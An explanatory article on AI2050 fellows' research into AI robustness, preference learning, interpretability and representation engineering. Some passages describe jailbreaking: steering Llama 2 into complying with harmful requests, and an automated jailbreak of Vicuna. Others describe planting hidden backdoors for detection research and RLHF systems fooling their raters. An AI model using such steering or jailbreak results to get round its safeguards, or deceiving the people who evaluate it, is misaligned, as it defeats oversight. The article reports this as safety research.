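# Research by Schmidt Sciences AI2050 fellows on AI safety, interpretability and robustness

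## The AI2050 fellowships and how a paper is tied to them

AI2050 is a Schmidt Sciences fellowship programme for researchers who work on open problems in artificial intelligence (AI). Schmidt Sciences is the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. Every fellow starts by imagining that it is 2050 and AI has done society a great deal of good, then considers which problems people solved and which opportunities they took to bring that about. Schmidt Sciences calls this the programme's motivating question. Between 2022 and October 2026, the organisers chose 127 people to work on answers, including economists, chemists, philosophers and an artist. A minority study AI safety, which covers how AI systems fail or cause harm and how to prevent it. Their technical research ranges from mathematical proofs to tests of chatbots that people already use.

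### Awards, cohorts and money

Schmidt Futures, an earlier Schmidt philanthropy, launched AI2050 in 2022. It announced that Eric and Wendy Schmidt would commit $125 million over five years, with Eric Schmidt and James Manyika as co-chairs. A CNBC story carried by NBC San Diego described Manyika as Google's new head of technology and society. Schmidt Futures named Rediet Abebe, who studies AI and inequality, among the first fellows, but she told CNBC that she had declined the award, and she is not on the current roster. By March 2024 the programme had moved to Schmidt Sciences, a new charity that grew out of the scientific work of Schmidt Futures.

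AI2050 picks fellows through closed nominations, so nobody can apply. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* roster describes two kinds of award: Senior Fellowships for established leaders in a field, and Early Career Fellowships for postdoctoral researchers and academics who do not yet have tenure. The programme normally reserves five senior and fifteen early career awards a year, but it has exceeded that total every year since 2023. A fellowship now lasts three years. Earlier fellowships were shorter and, for junior researchers, fairly modest. Schmidt Sciences (2024) offered the early career fellows of the 2023 cohort up to $300,000 each over two years. Closed nominations also make the programme harder to evaluate, because there is no public pool of unsuccessful candidates to compare the fellows with.

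| Cohort | Senior | Early career | Total | Funding announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | 15 | 20 | part of the $125 million pledge |
| 2023 | 7 | 19 | 26 | up to $12.5 million |
| 2024 | 5 | 20 | 25 | up to $12 million |
| 2025 | 7 | 21 | 28 | more than $18 million |
| 2026 | 6 | 22 | 28 | up to $16 million |

The 2023 figure combines two announced amounts, $7 million that Schmidt Futures set aside for seven senior fellows and $5.5 million for the nineteen early career fellows. Senior awards therefore averaged about $1 million, more than three times the maximum for an early career award. Schmidt Sciences (2024) announced the 2024 amount in December of that year, and Schmidt Sciences also announced the larger sum for 2025. The American Bazaar reported that the 2025 cohort brought the total to 99 fellows in eight countries. The newest 28 fellows followed on 1 October 2026, the date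 of the headline in Schmidt Sciences' *News and Updates*. Kohlhaas (2026), in *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*, puts their funding at up to $16 million over three years, slightly less than for the equally large 2025 cohort.

The amounts announced from 2023 onward total somewhat under $60 million, less than half of the pledge. This total doesn't show how much the Schmidts have spent, because it leaves out the first cohort and any further money fellows may receive for collaborations and computing.

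### Which fellows work on safety

AI2050 gives awards for work on ten "hard problems" listed in Manyika's *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, last updated in June 2023. Most concern how AI affects society: its use in science and medicine, its economic effects, access to it, competition between states, and what people should do with their lives once machines have taken over the work. Problems 2 and 3 are the ones about safety.

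Problem 2 covers the safety, security and robustness of AI systems, and other shortcomings that could cause harm or reduce public trust, especially where a failure would have serious consequences. Manyika's examples include biased or toxic output, factual errors, privacy, security and the difficulty of explaining what a system does. Problem 3 concerns the control of increasingly powerful AI and its alignment with people, up to and including artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. His examples include goals that designers specify wrongly or that drift over time, systems that rewrite themselves, catastrophic risks, and "provably beneficial systems". Manyika uses "solve" in a sense that can mean only staying well ahead of a problem as AI keeps changing. That standard is sensible for problems that change, but it is hard to say when anyone has met it.

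Robustness is how well a model keeps behaving correctly when its inputs or setting change, or when it is trained further. A vision system is not robust if a few stickers on a stop sign make it mistake the sign for something else. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. Interpretability is the study of what a model computes internally and how that produces its behaviour. Much of the fellows' research concerns foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are the best-known example.

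The number of fellows who work on AI safety, interpretability or robustness depends on the definition used, and the roster gives only names and posts. A workable rule is to count as a safety fellow anyone whose research is mainly about the robustness or security of AI models, the learning of human preferences, interpretability, or the evaluation of models for failures and risks, whatever label AI2050 gives the project. By that rule, roughly 16 of the first 99 fellows qualify. About 25 apply AI to a science, such as Kelly Chibale in drug discovery or Gege Wen in carbon storage. A little over twenty work on economics, law, politics, philosophy or the arts, including the economists David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson. The remaining third or so mostly work on general machine learning, robotics, theory, or applications such as health.

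A broader definition of safety research would add Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who writes on alignment; Krishna Pillutla, who works on privacy; and perhaps ten others. That would raise the safety share from about a sixth to somewhat over a quarter.

AI2050's own labels are a poor guide to which fellows work on safety. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, is using the fellowship to look for a way to build general-purpose AI that can be proved safe, but AI2050 labels the project "Capabilities" on Russell's *Fellows Community* page. The reason seems to be that the project falls under Hard Problem 1, which is about making AI more powerful and more general. Schmidt Sciences assigns it to that problem in its *Community Perspective* interview with Russell, and describes the problem in words close to Manyika's heading for problems 1 to 3 together. Someone who searched the fellows' pages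 for "Alignment" would find Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt but miss Russell. They would also miss Percy Liang of Stanford, who measures what language models can do and where they fail, because AI2050 labels Liang's work "Assurance".

Sorted by what they study, the main safety fellows of the first four cohorts are these:

- Robustness and security: Aditi Raghunathan and Huan Zhang (2022), Nicolas Papernot (2023), Eric Wong and Chaowei Xiao (2024), Dawn Song and Christian Schroeder de Witt (2025)
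- Learning from human preferences and provable safety: Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2022), Chelsea Finn (2023)
- The inner workings and training of models: Dan Hendrycks, Hima Lakkaraju and Jacob Steinhardt (2023), Roger Grosse (2024), Adam Gleave (2025)
- Evaluation: Percy Liang (2022)

Several fellows could go in more than one row, including Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI. *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* describes a project that borrows a routine from computer security. A "red team" first builds models with sophisticated hidden behaviours, and a "blue team" then develops tools to find and remove them. The tools are meant to catch both backdoors planted by an attacker and misalignment that nobody intended. Because the researchers know what is hidden in the models, they can check whether a tool has found it. It is a separate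 and harder question whether tools that work on planted behaviours also work on ones that arise by themselves.

### The safety projects of 2026

At least six of the 28 fellows of 2026 work on safety. Schmidt Sciences named them only in October, so what follows are plans.

Francis Bach, a research director at the French institute Inria and one of the six senior fellows, wants to audit AI systems from outside. ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers, describes the plan as a separate auditing layer that would compare a system's observed behaviour, and its behaviour in controlled tests, with safety constraints that people have written down. The auditor would decide whether the evidence supports a given action, whether the system needs more information first, or whether it should defer. It could only catch breaches of the written constraints.

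Two early career fellows are studying what happens when AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, work together. Sahar Abdelnabi, of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, is concerned that agents trust each other too much, so that one compromised agent could mislead the others or get private data out of them. Abdelnabi plans to combine safeguards in the architecture with reasoning that the agents learn, and to add policy controls on top. Daniel Fried of Carnegie Mellon University is approaching the same problem through language. Kohlhaas reports that Fried will study how agents can verify each other's commitments and base what they tell each other on explicit plans, in a form that people can follow.

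Andrea Bajcsy, also at Carnegie Mellon, works on robots. Developers increasingly control robots with general-purpose models trained on huge datasets that outsiders cannot inspect, and these models can behave unpredictably once the robot is in use. Bajcsy intends to steer the models while they operate, so that a robot interprets its instructions properly, predicts the consequences of its actions, and asks for help when it should. Maksym Andriushchenko, Abdelnabi's colleague in Tübingen, will work on measuring the capabilities and risks of AI. The sixth is Florian Tramèr, who is known for research on attacks against machine learning systems.

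Four of these projects (Bach's, Abdelnabi's, Fried's and Bajcsy's) are about systems that act. Liang's 2022 project, by contrast, set out to understand foundation models such as GPT-3, which produced text for a person to read. Other projects in the new cohort have little to do with safety. Sendhil Mullainathan will try to turn patterns that AI detects into testable theories (Moore and Halpern, 2026, *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*), and Chris Maddison will address data scarcity in drug discovery (University of Toronto, *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery*).

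### Three grades of link between a paper and the fellowship

Not everything AI2050 fellows write can be credited to the programme. Some of their best-known work predates the award, and a fellow can hold other grants alongside it. A fellow's paper can be tied to the programme in one of three ways.

A *listed output* is a paper that AI2050 names under "Project Artifacts" on a fellow's page, or that Schmidt Sciences lists elsewhere as an AI2050 output. An *acknowledged paper* is one whose authors name AI2050 as a source of support. Some papers are both. An *unconfirmed paper* is a fellow's paper for which neither link has been found. AI2050 may well have funded it, but there is no good reason to count it as the programme's work.

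AI2050 lists ten entries for Liang and five for Russell. On its *Fellows Community* pages for the 2023 cohort, it lists one paper for Steinhardt, *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), and none for Hendrycks. Yet in its *Community Perspective* on Hendrycks, AI2050 describes his project as the development of representation engineering, a way of reading and altering a model's internal states, and he and his colleagues have published on this. The programme's stated policy is that the work it supports is open and published. An empty list is therefore more likely a sign of incomplete record-keeping than of a lack of results.

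The longer lists also need care. On Liang's *Fellows Community* page, three of the ten entries are about Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a suite of tests for comparing language models. They are the main paper, a shorter journal version and an introductory piece. Nika Haghtalab, another 2023 fellow, co-wrote Steinhardt's one paper, so counting papers by fellow could include it twice. One of Russell's five papers examines the inside of a chess-playing neural network, although his project description presents an alternative to that kind of AI. AI2050 evidently lists some work that a fellow did during the award but outside the plan.

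Dates can also make it hard to tie a paper to a fellowship. Hendrycks's AI2050 biography mentions MMLU (2020), a widely used test of language models' knowledge, and GELU (2016), a component of many neural networks. Both are years older than the fellowship. Representation engineering is a less clear case. The paper that introduced it came out in October 2023, about five months before Schmidt Sciences announced Hendrycks's award, but the funding may have started before the announcement.

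Shared funding also makes it hard to tell what a fellowship contributed. HELM, which is listed on AI2050's site, began in 2022, the year of Liang's award, as Liang recounts in the *Community Perspective* interview. But Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker with a long-standing interest in AI risk, had been supporting Liang's research at Stanford since 2017. The listing doesn't show how much of HELM either funder paid for, or whether the suite would have been different without one of them. Acknowledgements help only a little, because authors usually name their funders without giving amounts. Schmidt Sciences is occasionally more specific about what an award bought. It reports that AI2050 support for Raghunathan paid for graduate researchers and came at a pivotal moment. This is a claim about the difference the money made, though it comes from the funder.

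Schmidt Sciences has a second programme for AI safety, and its papers do not count towards AI2050. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) introduced it with 27 projects on testing and evaluating AI systems. It is now called Science of Trustworthy AI. Unlike AI2050, it invites proposals, and Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* sets out its research questions for 2026. Its subjects overlap almost completely with those of the AI2050 safety fellows. For example, Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* includes projects on why an attack on one model often works on another and on the reliability of AI agents.

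Schmidt Sciences labels every paper in its *Scientific Outputs* by programme. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) is labelled Science of Trustworthy AI, while Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska's research into digital immortality in Poland, India and China is labelled AI2050. Schmidt Sciences also labels its awardees by programme, but one researcher may hold both kinds of grant. Percy Liang's entry, for example, is labelled "AI2050/AI Safety Science", so his name on a recent paper from his group doesn't show which programme supported it. Only a listing or the paper's acknowledgements can show that.

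## Mathematical guarantees and models of human preferences

Three fellows of the 2022 cohort, Huan Zhang, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell, work largely with proofs and formal models. Zhang proves that particular neural networks behave correctly over whole ranges of inputs. Hadfield-Menell and Russell have mostly studied what an AI system should aim for when people disagree or do not fully state their goals.

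### Proving that a network is robust

Certified robustness is a proof that a model's output stays correct for every input within a stated distance of a given one. Ordinary testing can't establish this, because even if a million slightly altered photographs of a stop sign don't fool the model, an attacker could still find one that does.

Zhang's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign develops α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), a program that searches for such proofs. It uses the margin, the network's score for the right answer minus its score for a given wrong answer. If the margin stays above zero for every permitted input, the network never gives that wrong answer.

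A network alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function. The most common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a tiny network with inputs x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.2, each free to move by 0.1 in either direction, and this margin:

margin = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

Interval bounds, the method that needs the least computation, track only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Here x1 + x2 lies between 1.0 and 1.4, and x1 − x2 between 0.6 and 1.0. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the lower limit for the margin is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0. The margin has to be above zero, so this limit is too low to prove anything. But this worst case can't occur, because it needs x1 to be 0.9 in one term and 1.1 in the other.

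Linear bounds avoid the error by keeping each quantity as an expression in the inputs. The margin becomes (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2. Since x2 is at least 0.1, the margin is at least 0.2, and the output is certified.

In real networks, many ReLUs have inputs that could be positive or negative, so no single straight line describes them. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial from Zhang's group, explains how the program encloses each of these ReLUs between two lines. For example, if the input z can be anything from −1 to 1, ReLU(z) is never above (z + 1)/2 and never below α·z, for any α between 0 and 1. Starting from the margin, the program works backwards through the layers and replaces each ReLU with whichever line gives the lower margin. The result is a linear expression in the inputs that the true margin can't fall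 below, and the minimum of that expression is easy to calculate. One such pass takes about as long as the backward pass that computes gradients in training.

The gap between the lines makes the result too pessimistic, and this slack can build up over many layers. When the bound is inconclusive, α,β-CROWN uses branch-and-bound. It splits the problem into smaller cases, computes a bound for each, discards the cases it has proved and splits the rest again. In the example, splitting the range of x1 at 1.0 lets even interval bounds succeed, with a margin of at least 0.1 in each half. A verifier can also split on a ReLU, treating positive and negative inputs as separate cases, because the function is exactly linear in each.

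A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of cases at once. The program usually looks for a counterexample before it attempts a proof, and if time runs out, it returns neither.

The verifier won its first competition in 2021, a year before Zhang's award, so AI2050 can claim credit for only part of its later development. Schmidt Sciences' *Huan Zhang* lists *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024), which extended the splitting method beyond ReLU and is now part of α,β-CROWN. Two later papers that improve the verifier are unconfirmed, as is the tutorial. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) uses the cases already proved to derive extra constraints on the remaining ones, while *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) removes regions of the input space that no longer need checking.

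### How large a network can be

In 2026 α,β-CROWN won the annual neural network verification competition for the sixth year running. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it scored 2,344 out of 2,400 points in the main track. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by finding a counterexample. Its team had proposed seven of the 24 problem sets, although the entrants voted on which sets to include.

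The runner-up, Vibecheck, scored 2,278.6. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Part of its method follows an earlier version of CROWN, so the result also suggests that others can build on what Zhang's group publishes.

Two of the problem sets, with 400 problems in total, concern image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each problem had a time limit of 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN left only 209 problems unsolved in the whole track, so it must have solved at least 191 of these 400. Most of those solutions were probably proofs, since few of the problems had known counterexamples.

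Larger permitted changes make certification much harder. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, one of the competition's organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on six classifiers trained for certified robustness, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, the best network classified 83.54% of unaltered images correctly. The verifier could certify 66.04% when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. At 8 steps, the best certified figure was 35.49%. A wider version of the first network classified more unaltered images correctly (85.37%), but fewer could be certified (60.28%), and the verifier ran out of time on 14% of its images.

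Large language models, which use an architecture called the transformer, are far beyond this range. Two of the competition's problem sets include transformers but let only four or five inputs vary. The set devoted to transformers that classify images lets every colour value change, but its two networks have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as either network and about 46,000 times as many as the largest of the classifiers with a 100-second limit.

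More computing power alone wouldn't close the gap, because a proof also needs a precise statement of what counts as correct. A small change to a photograph of a stop sign shouldn't change its label, but nobody has a comparable rule for every acceptable answer to a question. The competition's language problems avoid this difficulty. A language model turns sentences into lists of numbers, and the tools verify only a separate classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, that sorts those lists into two classes. *COLD-Attack* (2024), the only one of Zhang's listed outputs whose title mentions large language models, is about jailbreaking them, which means getting them to produce material that their developers trained them to refuse.

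Verification is more practical for small networks that control machines. Zhang told Schmidt Sciences that it would be overkill for advertising or product recommendations but is essential for aircraft and medical devices. Another listed output, *Lyapunov-stable neural control for state and output feedback* (2024), concerns small control networks. A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If a drone's controller lowers that number at every step, the drone will settle at its target. A verifier can check that it does so across a whole region of positions and speeds.

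The competition includes a problem of this type with six inputs. Its proposers approximated the drone's physics with a small neural network, so a proof applies to the approximation and not directly to a real drone.

A verification result also depends on the verifier's code being correct. Ladner and colleagues recorded one α,β-CROWN answer as incorrect or missing a counterexample, compared with 94 for the fourth-placed tool. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. The organisers eventually want to require tools to produce proofs of the properties they verify, which would reduce the need to trust the tools.

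### Learning from people who disagree

People agree on what a stop sign is, but they often disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better. Preference learning fits a numerical reward to people's choices between outputs, then trains a model to score well on it. For chatbots, the usual form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers commonly assume that people choose output a over output b with this probability, where u is the reward:

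P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

When two options have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be chosen, and a larger gap between the rewards makes the choice more predictable. The formula treats disagreement as noise around a single scale of quality, even when the people choosing want different things.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what happens when that assumption fails. They studied "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who made the choice or which instructions they were following. The paper acknowledges Hadfield-Menell's AI2050 fellowship among its sources of support.

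The main theorem is that standard preference learning ranks outputs by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An output's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison with another output. The theorem assumes unlimited data and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. The ranking follows Borda count because, at the best fit, the number of wins predicted from the rewards matches each output's actual total, apart from a small correction that keeps the rewards from growing too large. An output with more wins therefore gets a higher reward, even if its supporters gain little from it.

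Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins 60% of comparisons, so preference learning ranks it first. But B has the higher average value, 0.94 compared with 0.6 for A, because the majority values it almost as much as A and the minority values it much more.

No other way of fitting the same comparisons can fix this. If the majority valued B at 0.1 instead of 0.9, A would still win 60% of the time, but B's average benefit would fall to 0.46 and A would be the better choice. The data would be identical in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that no method that deterministically produces a ranking from such comparisons can always recover the order of average benefit.

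The paper's example is a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. These users don't need information about the Pell Grant, an American scheme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the students who need the grant.

Borda count gives the same order as average benefit if the hidden differences affect every output in the same way, under mild conditions on how those differences vary. It also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which can be useful if those preferences are dangerous. However, it gives people a reason to lie. Someone who wants A to win can rank its closest rival below outputs they like even less.

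The proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each output instead of a single score. A wide range is a warning that something hidden may be affecting people's choices. Developers can then cautiously judge an output by the low end of its range.

The researchers tested this on a public Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons favor the more helpful response and half favor the more harmless one. They hid which was which, then checked whether each reward model preferred safe or harmful responses to a set of jailbreak prompts. They also measured how often each model agreed with people about which of two ordinary responses was more helpful.

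| Training data | Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Range of scores (bell curve) | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Same, judged by the low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Range of scores (fixed steps) | 32.1% | 66.2% |
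| Both | Same, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best version failed about half as often as the standard model trained on both halves, but was two percentage points less helpful. Without the cautious step, the new models did worse than the standard one. The method also detected that the two kinds of data had been mixed. In the bell-curve version, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined.

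This is good evidence that the method can detect a conflict between two sets of instructions, but weaker evidence about conflicts between people, which the experiment didn't isolate. The experiment also tested only the reward models, and a chatbot trained on the new scores might behave differently. The remedy can't avoid the impossibility result either, because it learns from the same kind of comparisons.

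### Assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine acting in the same environment. Both receive the same reward, but it depends on a goal that only the person knows. At each step the machine has to choose the action with the best expected result, given the goals that still seem plausible from the person's actions so far. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues set out an influential version in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in 2016, six years before the AI2050 awards.

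The assistance game is attractive for safety because a machine that is unsure of the goal has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. In RLHF, a system can earn a high reward by fooling the person who rates it. In an assistance game, deceiving the person brings no benefit in itself, because the reward depends on the person's actual goal. But the machine needs an accurate model of how people act on their goals. If that model is inaccurate, the machine may become confident about the wrong goal.

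In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), including Russell, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistant than when working alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for a human expert. The paper's link to AI2050 is unconfirmed, because it isn't on Russell's AI2050 list and its acknowledgements credit Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation, among others, but not AI2050.

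Hadfield-Menell's AI2050 project on the same problem is more clearly documented. Schmidt Sciences' *Humility by Design* presents the method Goals from Open-Ended Dialogue (GOOD) as AI2050 work. An AI agent using GOOD lists several goals the user might have, estimates how likely each one is and asks clarifying questions. It acts only when the answers have reduced the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell says the grant paid for graduate students and computing, and freed him to try unconventional ideas.

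The experiments also showed a limitation of the basic assistance game, which treats the person's goal as fixed from the start. People rarely arrived with a complete plan, and many changed their minds once they learned what the agent could do. Hadfield-Menell anticipated part of this problem in his fellowship project. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, the project aims to build systems that can revise the set of rewards they consider possible, taking account of how much influence they have over the world.

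Schmidt Sciences writes that Hadfield-Menell "proved" that AI systems can track uncertainty about users' goals by asking questions, but the evidence it describes is experimental. It reports no success rates or comparisons with other methods. The experiments are a reason to take GOOD seriously, but they are much weaker evidence than the hidden-context theorem.

### Russell's project and its papers

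Russell's AI2050 project is more ambitious than any of this work. He is seeking an alternative to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies today's leading AI systems. Russell told Schmidt Sciences that he wants AI whose workings, knowledge, goals and future behaviour people can understand rigorously. He hopes to show that this kind of AI is powerful as well as safe, and so draw effort away from the systems large technology companies are building.

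The main tool is probabilistic programming. A programmer writes down how the observed facts could have come about, including the chance events, and the computer works backwards from the facts to their likely causes. Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell* illustrates the idea with the LIGO gravitational-wave detector. Its inventors needed to know physics and couldn't have learned to design it from billions of earlier detectors. The project would combine such programs with formal verification and a theory of how to assemble intelligent agents from separate components.

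Of the five listed outputs, *SMCP3* (2023) is the closest to this plan. It improves sequential Monte Carlo, a technique that keeps many weighted guesses about what is true and updates them as evidence arrives. Better inference would make probabilistic programs more useful, but this matters for safety only if people go on to build safe systems with those programs.

*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) is less closely related to the plan. It is about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and why deep learning methods succeed at some tasks and fail at others. The effective horizon is roughly how many steps ahead a simple search must look to find the best next action. Knowing this could help researchers predict when training will work, which again bears only indirectly on safety.

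Two more papers are indirectly relevant. *Diffusion on Syntax Trees for Program Synthesis* (2024) trains a neural network to write programs by editing them step by step, and people can inspect a program more easily than a network. *Who Needs to Know?* (2023) examines how much agents must know about one another to coordinate well, which also matters when machines work with people. Of the five papers, only the one on look-ahead in a chess network bears directly on safety, through interpretability.

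None of the five presents a formally verified agent, or a general-purpose system that competes with deep learning.

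## Experiments on the inner workings and training of models

The chess network in Russell's listed work has 109 million parameters, almost 30 times as many as the largest classifier that α,β-CROWN handled within 100 seconds. Researchers can't yet prove much about a network that large, but they can change something inside it and measure the effect.

Most of these experiments work on activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Unlike parameters, which stay fixed after training, activations vary with the input. A probe is a small model trained to read specific information from another model's activations. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not be using it. To test whether it is, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes.

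### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, combines a neural network with a separate search through possible future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network processes a position once and gives a probability for each legal move, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It could do this by recognising familiar patterns or by working out what happens later in the game. The paper acknowledges AI2050, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute.

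Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles. They dropped those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since pattern recognition might be enough to solve them, and those that Leela itself got wrong. That left about 22,500. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

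The main technique, activation patching, replaces activations from one position with those from another. The researchers made a second version of each puzzle with one small change, such as an extra piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network. Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could run it on the original puzzle and, at one layer, replace the activations for a single square with those from the altered version.

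In the tenth of the 15 layers, patching the square where the player's *next* move would land (h4 in the example) cut the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching even the most sensitive of the squares with no obvious role in the puzzle had less than a third of that effect, measured in log odds.

The researchers then looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. One head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the landing square of the later move back to that of the first. Cutting this link did more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together. In over 10% of puzzles, the loss was equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. Other heads follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the researchers stopped these heads from carrying information out of the later landing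 square, the loss was at least as large in 60% of the puzzles tested.

Finally, a probe identified the landing square of the later move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random parameters, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself. Together with the patching results, this is strong evidence that the network uses information about future moves, at least in difficult positions. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The selected puzzles contain unusually many sacrifices, so some of the mechanism may be specific to sacrifices.

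Planning inside a network matters for safety because people who see only the network's output can't tell what it is planning for. A model that has learned to plan for the wrong goal might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues suggest studying such risks on a small scale in chess networks.

Chess is an easy case, though. The researchers knew from hand-built chess programs what look-ahead involves, they could guess where the network would store a move, and they had a known best line to compare with its activations. They would have none of these advantages in studying a language model that is writing a business plan. Look-ahead is also more useful in chess than in most tasks.

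*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that Leela contains information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also found evidence that the network considers several lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues hadn't tested. How far the network looks ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that learned priors, the network's general preferences for certain moves, can override its look-ahead, so finding a planning mechanism is not enough to predict what a network will do.

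### Representation engineering

Representation engineering, the subject of Dan Hendrycks's project, looks for patterns across many activations that correspond to a concept such as honesty. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, with Hendrycks as the last-named author, extracted a direction for honesty in this way:

1. They took true statements and had a chatbot process each one twice, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to be dishonest.
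2. They recorded the activations at matching points in the two versions. The statement was the same, so the difference came mainly from the instruction.
3. They collected these differences over many statements and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the main direction they had in common.

Typically, between 5 and 128 examples are enough. The result is a list of numbers, v, as long as the list of activations in one layer. To read the model's honesty, one measures how far its current activations point along v. To change it, one adds v while the model is writing:

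new activations = old activations + c·v

Here c sets the strength, and a negative c pushes the model towards dishonesty. When v was subtracted, a chatbot that had correctly named Everest as the highest mountain placed it in the United States. A chatbot told to lie gave the right answer when v was added.

The direction distinguished honest from dishonest instructions in over 90% of new examples. Zou and colleagues also tested whether they could use it to control a model's answers. They ran this test on two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chatbot with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

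| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| One fixed direction added | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Direction recomputed for each input | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| Model retrained to imitate the recomputed direction | 42.3% | 47.5% |

The often-quoted gain of 18 percentage points came from recomputing the direction for every input, which takes more than three times as much computation. The simple method described above, which uses a fixed direction, added only 3 to 6.5 points.

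In a separate test on how pleasant or unpleasant a situation is, the direction that classified examples most accurately had almost no effect on the model's behavior when the researchers added it. Other directions had unwanted effects. Llama 2 refused every request in a set of harmful instructions, but complied with all of them once the researchers added a direction for happiness.

Hendrycks told Schmidt Sciences that he hopes to build "circuit breakers", which would stop a model as soon as representations of harm become active. Developers would then not have to train the model against every possible jailbreak. The 2023 paper contains an early version of the idea. Under an automated jailbreak, the chatbot Vicuna refused only 16% of harmful instructions. When the researchers amplified its internal signal for harmfulness, it refused 83%, but the share of harmless instructions it followed fell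 from 98% to 92%.

The original method's link to the AI2050 fellowship is unconfirmed, because the paper predates the announcement of Hendrycks's award and its main text ends without acknowledgements.

Other researchers have since tested the reliability of such directions, usually called steering vectors. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that their effect varied greatly between inputs, and that for several concepts a reasonable change to the prompt could make the vector fail. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of prompt for producing the vectors. Vectors from all seven types had the intended effect on average, but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs.

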